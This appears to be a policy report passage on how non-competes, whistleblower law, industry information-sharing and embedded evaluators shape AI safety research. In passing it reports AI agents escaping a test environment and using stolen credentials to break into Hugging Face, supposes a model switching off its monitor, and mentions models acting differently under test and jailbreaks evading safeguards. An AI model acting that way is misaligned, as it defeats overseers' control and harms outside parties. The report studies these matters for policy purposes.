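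British courts still enforce non-competes only if they are reasonable. In a 2025 working paper, the government asked for views on several reforms, including a complete ban, a ban for people earning below a certain salary and a limit on how long a clause can last. None of them appears to have become law. A ban for low earners would do nothing for DeepMind's London researchers, while a three-month limit, which an earlier government proposed in 2023, would halve the six-month clauses that staff have described. Employers might respond by lengthening garden leave, unless the reform covered that too.

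### Trade secret suits where non-competes are void

A company in California can't stop an engineer from joining a rival, but it can sue both of them for taking trade secrets. A suit can have some of the same effects as a non-compete. It costs the new employer money, lets the old one demand internal documents, and may lead a judge to restrict what the engineer does while the case is pending.

Courts in some states accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a judge bar someone from a job at a competitor on the assumption that they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets. The effect is close to that of a non-compete, though the employee never signed one. California's courts reject the doctrine, so a company there needs evidence that someone has taken secrets or is threatening to use them.

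Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of stealing secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

A judge dismissed the case before trial. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees. The dismissal was "with prejudice" (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*), so xAI cannot file the same claims again unless it wins an appeal.

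The ruling makes hiring from rivals safer for a lab that does not ask recruits for secrets, but it does less to protect the recruits. xAI also sued Li himself, and in September 2025 it reportedly won a temporary order that kept him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. While such an order lasts, it has much the same effect on an engineer as a non-compete.

OpenAI could easily afford to defend itself for most of a year. A safety startup with ten employees might withdraw a job offer as soon as it received a lawyer's letter, and the public would never hear about it.

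Companies generally do not seem to replace non-competes with lawsuits. A study by Starr, Greenwood and Kobayashi, included in Starr's 2023 presentation, found no increase in trade secret suits after states banned non-competes. AI companies may be an exception, because a single training method can be worth far more than most companies' secrets.

### What this suggests for safety researchers

No known study covers AI safety researchers. The speech-recognition specialists are probably the closest comparison. Like them, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have narrow skills that few employers need, and most of the employers who pay well for those skills compete with one another. Based on the Michigan results, non-competes should limit these researchers' job moves more than the average inventor's.

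It is hard to say how much more. The 8.1% effect in Michigan is an average over all inventors, many of whom had not signed a non-compete. Nearly half the engineers in a later survey by Marx said an employer had asked them to sign one. If the same was true in Michigan and the law affected only those who signed, their moves would have fallen by about 16%. In the experiment with recruiters, the clause reduced moves between the two firms by roughly 26 to 34%. DeepMind's staff might respond less than either group if they receive full pay during the waiting period.

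The results on patents apply less well to AI companies, which file so few. The explanation for those results should still hold, because researchers who change labs bring their know-how with them. A safety team may learn more from a new colleague who has seen a monitoring system fail than from a published description of one that worked.

Non-competes probably do less to encourage safety research than other research. A lab spends more on research when it expects to keep an advantage over its rivals, but it loses little if a rival learns how to stop models from sabotaging code. It may even gain, since an accident at one lab could bring stricter rules for all of them. A startup that sells safety tools has more to lose, because a frontier lab could hire away the people who built its product. But the startup could rely on NDAs and on shares that staff earn over several years. Starr's *The Economics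 of Noncompete Clauses* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that less restrictive terms seem to protect companies' interests in many cases.

A non-compete could sometimes spread safety knowledge more widely. People who sign one tend to move to organisations that do not compete with their old employer, which for a safety researcher might be a university or a government testing institute. Research done there is more likely to reach every lab than research done at a rival. However, these employers would usually pay much less and could seldom give researchers access to a frontier model's internals.

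## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the limits of whistleblower law

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if their account is accurate, US whistleblower law probably did not protect their conversations with outsiders, because it generally covers only reports to the government or within the company.

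### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and Balesni also worked on the investigation, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

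OpenAI has described the alleged offences only in general terms. A spokesperson said the three had gone "outside established company procedures" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). OpenAI accused them of repeated violations that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

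The more specific claims come from journalists. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, were set to disappear on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

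The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". In the letter and in posts on X, they gave their own accounts of why OpenAI had fired them.

| Researcher | Safety work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
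|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' written reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Testing alignment; seeking agreement between labs on keeping models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Helping to lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, and reported the accident within minutes |

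Wang says her alleged offence involved no outside organisation. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally and did not tell him what he had said wrong, or when. The three say OpenAI never raised with them a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They also deny telling The Information about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the leak hurt their own efforts to get labs to limit such designs.

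The public still does not know what information reached outsiders, who received it, or which written rule forbade sharing it. Redwood had permission to see some internal records during the investigation, so the chats with Greenblatt could have been part of that work or well outside it. If the messages have disappeared, OpenAI may be unable to show what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to show they were harmless.

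Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The deadline for a reply was 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR became one of the company's four embedded assessors in November.

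### The 2024 dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI fired them after an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the firings followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

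In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, removed anything he thought sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

He also said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

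In both cases, safety researchers say they removed the sensitive parts of their work before showing it to outsiders, and OpenAI, which has not published the details, says they broke its rules. But Aschenbrenner seems to have chosen his readers, whereas OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. An employee in Korbak's position has more reason to think sharing is allowed, and may also share much more.

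### Breach of trust or punishment

OpenAI had a legitimate interest in controlling what its safety researchers shared. Such researchers need access to unreleased models, security arrangements and records of accidents, and a company can hardly give that access to people who decide for themselves what to tell outsiders. Details of a lab's infrastructure could also help someone steal a model. But METR and Redwood were investigating how AI agents had escaped from a test system, which is a question about infrastructure, so Bloomberg's report is consistent with either a dangerous leak or normal cooperation.

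Others see the firings as punishment for working with outside safety groups. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, emphasises the timing. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days after that OpenAI fired the researchers.

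The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because a company about to let more outsiders in might well check how its staff handle secrets. If OpenAI wanted to keep safety concerns quiet, the firings also worked badly, since the researchers published their letter within about a week and members of Congress began asking questions. The firings could still have frightened the remaining staff, who matter more if the aim is to stop information from leaving.

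A record of OpenAI punishing people who raised concerns would be better evidence for this reading. The House letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives' reported answer was that testing needed to be quick to keep the release on schedule. If true, this shows that executives overruled a warning, but not that they retaliated against the employees who gave it.

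Both sides could also be sincere. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". A researcher who followed that summer's usual practices could have broken a rule that the company's investigators later interpreted strictly. The letter asks OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

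Until OpenAI publishes such rules, its researchers have reason to say less than they are allowed to. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher would lose $2 million in future pay and shares if fired, and sees a 2% chance of being fired over a call with an evaluator. The call has an expected cost of $40,000 and no personal benefit. If a clear rule cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $2,000. Vague rules therefore discourage harmless conversations, whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing the three researchers.

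### What California law protects

In California, an employer can usually dismiss someone at any time, for any reason that is not illegal. OpenAI therefore did not need to prove in court that the researchers had broken an NDA. To win a case, the researchers would have to show that their dismissal was unlawful, for example because it was retaliation against a whistleblower.

The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. They can report it to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law research group, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. Nolan reports that Bullock thought there probably shouldn't be one, but withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three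 researchers.

California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some reports about dangers that are not illegal. It covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An OpenAI salesperson who overheard the three researchers would not qualify because of the job requirement. The researchers themselves probably would have.

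Contractors do not qualify either, nor do employees of most AI safety startups, because these startups only test other people's models and do not train models of that size. A startup employee who discovers that a frontier model is dangerous has to rely on the general law, which applies only if the employee suspects a breach.

SB 53 protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.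 A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people might do as much harm without meeting the definition.

Employees can also report a violation of SB 53, which may be easier to identify. The act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. An employee who learns that their company skipped a test it had promised to run can report this without estimating how many people might die.

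Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they have done in response. A company cannot use an NDA or any other contract to prevent these reports. SB 53 therefore frees covered staff from part of the confidentiality that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about, but it does not give those staff a right to warn the public.

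An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for a legitimate reason. Even so, a company's motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

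Balesni says he discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with board members and senior executives. If he warned them of a catastrophic danger and OpenAI fired him for it, SB 53 might protect him, regardless of what he also told outsiders. But by his own account, OpenAI objected to his conversations with outside groups, which the act does not cover. Similarly, if the act had existed in 2024, it would have been much more likely to protect Aschenbrenner for his memo to the board than for the document he sent to other researchers.

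### The federal bills

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Federal protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws cover only breaches of the law, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait until a catastrophe is likely. An employee who thought a model could cause ten deaths might therefore be protected under the bill but not under SB 53's catastrophic-risk test.

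The bill covers reports within the company and to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. Someone whose employer retaliated could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and the employer could not use a contract signed beforehand to force the dispute into private arbitration.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, so an OpenAI employee cannot rely on them.

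Sayidali and colleagues support whistleblowers and want Congress to go further than Grassley's bill. But even a stronger bill would leave most exchanges between researchers unprotected if it kept the same list of permitted recipients for disclosures.

### European and British rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive covers current and former employees, job applicants and contractors. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

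A report must still concern a breach, but the AI Act prohibits some careless behaviour that would be lawful in most of the United States. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An employee who sees a company ignore such a risk may therefore have a breach to report.

The directive can also protect someone who goes public. Usually they must first have reported the breach to the authorities, with or without telling the company, and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they have good reason to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. If the disclosure meets these conditions, the employer cannot rely on a confidentiality clause.

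National courts apply these rules, so they are most useful to people who work in the EU. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip but would probably struggle to use European law to get their job back.

Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but a British law from 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are revealing a danger to someone's health or safety and that doing so is in the public interest. Reports to the employer or an appropriate regulator get the most protection, and reports to anyone else usually have to meet stricter conditions. The law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, so Google could not use its lifetime ban on criticism to punish a valid safety report to a regulator. A general complaint in a newspaper that the company is careless might well not qualify, though.

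### Four ways to disclose the same finding

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab in California finds that an unreleased model switches off the software monitoring it in 3 of every 100 test runs, and the lab has decided not to tell anyone outside. The researcher could take the result to a regulator, a manager, an outside evaluator or the public. The table shows the legal protection the researcher would have in each case. The EU column applies to a colleague who finds the same thing in Paris.

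| Disclosure | California law, including SB 53 | Grassley's bill, if Congress passed it | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | Yes, for a suspected breach or catastrophic danger | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger | Yes, for a suspected breach |
| Report to a manager | Yes, on the same grounds | Yes, on the same grounds | Yes, on the same grounds |
| Message to an outside evaluator | No | No | Probably not |
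| Published paper | No | No | Only if reporting has failed or special conditions apply |

The researcher's safest choice is to tell the California attorney general. A model that disables its monitor might be evading its developer's control, so SB 53 could apply if the researcher reasonably believed that this could lead to a catastrophe. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That immunity would not help if the result were alarming but the lab had broken no law.

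The attorney general's office might not have anyone who can judge how serious the result is. Other labs would not learn of it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and the state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymous totals. The report might lead the state to investigate one company while its competitors train models with the same fault.

A manager is more likely to understand the result and can order the team to fix the model. But a report to a manager keeps the knowledge inside the company, which in this example already has it. For the researcher, the report's main legal value is as a record in case the lab later retaliates.

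An evaluator such as METR could often judge the result better than a government lawyer, and might know whether other labs' models do the same thing. But the researcher would need the lab's permission to share it, because whistleblower law treats a specialist who has promised secrecy much like any other outsider.

A published paper would help other researchers the most, because they could repeat the test on models they have access to. In California, the lab could fire the author and sue them for violating the NDA. The author's colleague in Paris might be protected if they had first reported a breach to the AI Office and waited months without an adequate response. The EU directive could then protect the paper but probably not a private message to METR, because its exceptions cover telling the public but not telling a private expert.

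All these laws protect people who report a danger or a breach to someone in authority. Most safety research is more routine. For example, a researcher might find that a popular monitoring method misses a fifth of the sabotage it is meant to catch. Every lab using the method would benefit from knowing this, but the finding might reveal no breach or specific danger, so the laws might not cover sharing it. They are even less likely to cover sharing a method that works well.

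Protecting every disclosure made in the name of safety would create other problems. An employee could give a lab's training methods to a friend at a rival and claim to be worried about accidents. A court would then have to decide whether the worry was reasonable. Lawmakers could instead approve particular evaluators, bind them to confidentiality and protect employees who bring them safety results. The "Right to Warn" signatories similarly asked companies to allow reports to an independent expert body. Such a law might have protected some of the conversations for which Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI fired them, but it would not by itself let the evaluator tell other labs.

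## Sharing under contract: the Frontier Model Forum and outside evaluators

A confidentiality agreement can also make sharing possible, because a company will show an outsider more if the outsider promises not to pass it on. Since 2025 six large American companies have used such an agreement to exchange safety information. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, under terms that limit what the evaluators can publish.

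### How much safety research stays inside labs

A 2025 essay on LessWrong argues that frontier labs hold back useful safety research, so other labs repeat it or train more powerful models without it. The essay cites Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI said papers about a problem were much harder to publish if they didn't offer a solution.

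Other people gave the essayist a more favourable account. A former OpenAI employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers said much the same about their company, although teams there weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

None of these examples identifies a useful method that a lab kept from its rivals. The essayist thinks most unpublished work probably has an ordinary explanation, such as results too small to be worth writing up. The delayed and blocked papers at DeepMind are better evidence of a commercial motive.

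This report's clearest case of companies hoarding safety knowledge comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why companies in that industry rarely share crash data and found that some saw their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But those companies have to show that a car is safe before they can put it on the road, so safety knowledge leads directly to sales. AI companies mostly don't have to pass such a test, so they have less to gain from keeping a safety method to themselves.

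If the main obstacle to sharing research is the effort of writing papers, a private channel between labs could help a lot. A researcher can describe a failed experiment to a colleague at another lab in ten minutes, provided both employers allow it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies launched in July 2023 to work together on safety and security. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

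All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them. Capabilities of concern include a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

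The list does not mention training methods that make models more honest, experiments that failed, or accidents, though an accident might qualify if it exposed a vulnerability or a dangerous degree of autonomy. The members may share more than the list suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks.

That update also reports that the exchange helped members make their models safer, and that the Forum used it to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had reported it. The agreement is not public, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the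 sharing works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members exchange findings.

One reported use began in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies, according to a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, which is a cheap way to copy its abilities. There is a safety argument for preventing this, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies were also protecting their products.

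### Who is left out

Only members can take part in the exchange. The members Meserole named did not include DeepSeek, any AI safety startup, any university or any evaluator such as METR. They also did not include xAI, although the *AISN #83* newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists it among the six companies that signed September's White House accord on AI.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to give the wider safety field some tools that are too sensitive to publish. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the Forum's founding mandate as sharing between industry, civil society and government, so after three years the Forum has fulfilled only part of it.

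Suppose a startup sells a filter that blocks jailbreaks. The six member companies' collection of jailbreaks would be a good test of the filter, but the startup has to find its own examples, many of which the members probably already know. Academics who study why jailbreaks work have the same problem.

The Forum has a good reason to keep the group small, since a secret gets harder to keep with every person who knows it, as Conjecture's arithmetic on leaks showed. Secrecy matters much more for a working jailbreak, which anyone can use, than for a better way to monitor AI agents, so the Forum could share defences more widely than attacks.

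Private sharing might reduce publication. A lab's lawyers may more readily approve telling five other companies about a flaw than telling the public, because private disclosure is less likely to embarrass anyone. Once the other labs know, the researchers may feel less need to write a paper. There is no evidence that this has happened, but so little information about the exchange is public that it would be hard to notice.

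The Frontier Model Forum (2026) considers the current legal position inadequate. In a May issue brief, it called for clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly, including with governments. Antitrust law is one of its concerns.

### Why antitrust law makes rivals cautious

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that harm competition. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

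Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge, but that the uncertainty is enough to deter cautious companies. He points to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using only models that were already public. He suggests that the companies may have feared that going further would attract regulators' interest. They could also have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret from a competitor.

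The risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. These ratings are rough, since a court would look at the details:

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Low | It helps each company repair its own model |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Anyone with an account can use them |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Tests could reveal what a rival plans to sell, and when |
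| Agreeing to pause development of a dangerous type of model | High | A court could treat the pause as a limit on output |
| Agreeing on prices or customers | Illegal | A safety motive is no defence |

A joint pause might be the most useful of these for safety, but it is also one of the hardest to defend under antitrust law, because it looks like companies agreeing to make less of their product. Under one proposal, a lab whose model failed a safety test would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had dealt with the danger.

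OpenAI's charter contains a milder version of the same problem. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead. A company can legally decide by itself to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and Felstead thinks the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that such an agreement may never arise.

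Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses tied to specific dangers.
- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law.
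- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

The cybersecurity model would help most with sharing vulnerabilities and test results. It would not help with a pause, because a pause is an agreement to act rather than an exchange of information. Advance review requires no new law, but the labs would have to describe their plan to the agency that might sue them over it.

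Antitrust law gives labs a reason to be careful about private meetings, but it is a poor reason not to publish a safety method. A company that posts a paper online makes no agreement with a competitor, and anyone can read the paper, including startups.

It has not stopped the largest labs from working together either. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been cooperating for several weeks by mid-September. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they have since been planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. The body could spread good testing practices to companies outside the Forum. But if three dominant companies write a standard that only a very large company can afford to meet, smaller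 competitors would have a legitimate antitrust complaint.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly once they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, also points out that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that the risk depends partly on how the company monitors its models. Evaluators can study these things only if the company gives them inside access, and the company will want a contract first.

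Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive information. It says some of what evaluators see could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

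METR can now publish what it finds at Anthropic unless the company has grounds to remove it. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies showed METR their most capable internal models, but METR could disclose only the non-public facts that each company approved.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Before it signed any agreements, it published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced separate arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own subject.

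METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in the most detail.

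| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed subjects, including some unreleased models | A handful of models, at least one of them internal |
| Possible redactions | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
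| Other limits | No company veto | Conversations with staff need confirmation | No published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer says that a team ignored an alarm, but Apollo can see no record of the alarm and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns from its staff.

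The limit on Transluce may matter more. Its team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish anything about the results. Apollo argued for inside access on the grounds that serious problems can arise long before a model is released, so this restriction keeps some of the most useful findings out of the public report. Transluce will give its full findings to OpenAI's overseers, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but competing labs with similar models will not see them.

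If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. The committee is independent of the executives but belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Publicity is probably Transluce's best protection, because it will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can tell readers if redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

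In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that the access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he thinks the company is retreating from Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

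Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, though they have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If the first reports list many refusals, OpenAI will find it harder to offer the same terms again.

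Sharing under contract can also delay publication. If Apollo started in December, worked for four months and then gave OpenAI two months to fix what it found, the report would appear in June. By then, OpenAI may well have replaced some of the models the report describes. A delay is reasonable when publication would expose users to a flaw that OpenAI can repair, but there is less reason to delay a conclusion about how well the company tests its models.

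### What readers lose when a company withholds examples

Some redactions do little harm. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had left out, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He said the omissions did not change METR's conclusions or tone.

Other redactions could matter more. Suppose a lab calls its monitoring adequate in a public report but leaves out several examples of misbehaviour that its monitors missed. An evaluator reads the full version, concludes that the monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests, and says so in a published review.

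Someone who read only the lab's report would think too highly of its monitoring. The review would correct that, which is a benefit of letting an evaluator see the full text. But the review's readers still couldn't see how serious the weaknesses were or judge whether the evaluator had interpreted the examples correctly. Engineers at other labs couldn't check whether their own monitoring had the same gaps.

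The lab might have a good reason to withhold the examples, since a public list of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The lab could still show the examples in confidence to the people who build monitors at other labs. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers weaknesses in AI models and attempts to get around their safeguards, so it might be a suitable channel.

A shortened statement can also mislead without leaving out any examples. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The public statement fits that figure,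 but it would fit 1.3 equally well. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

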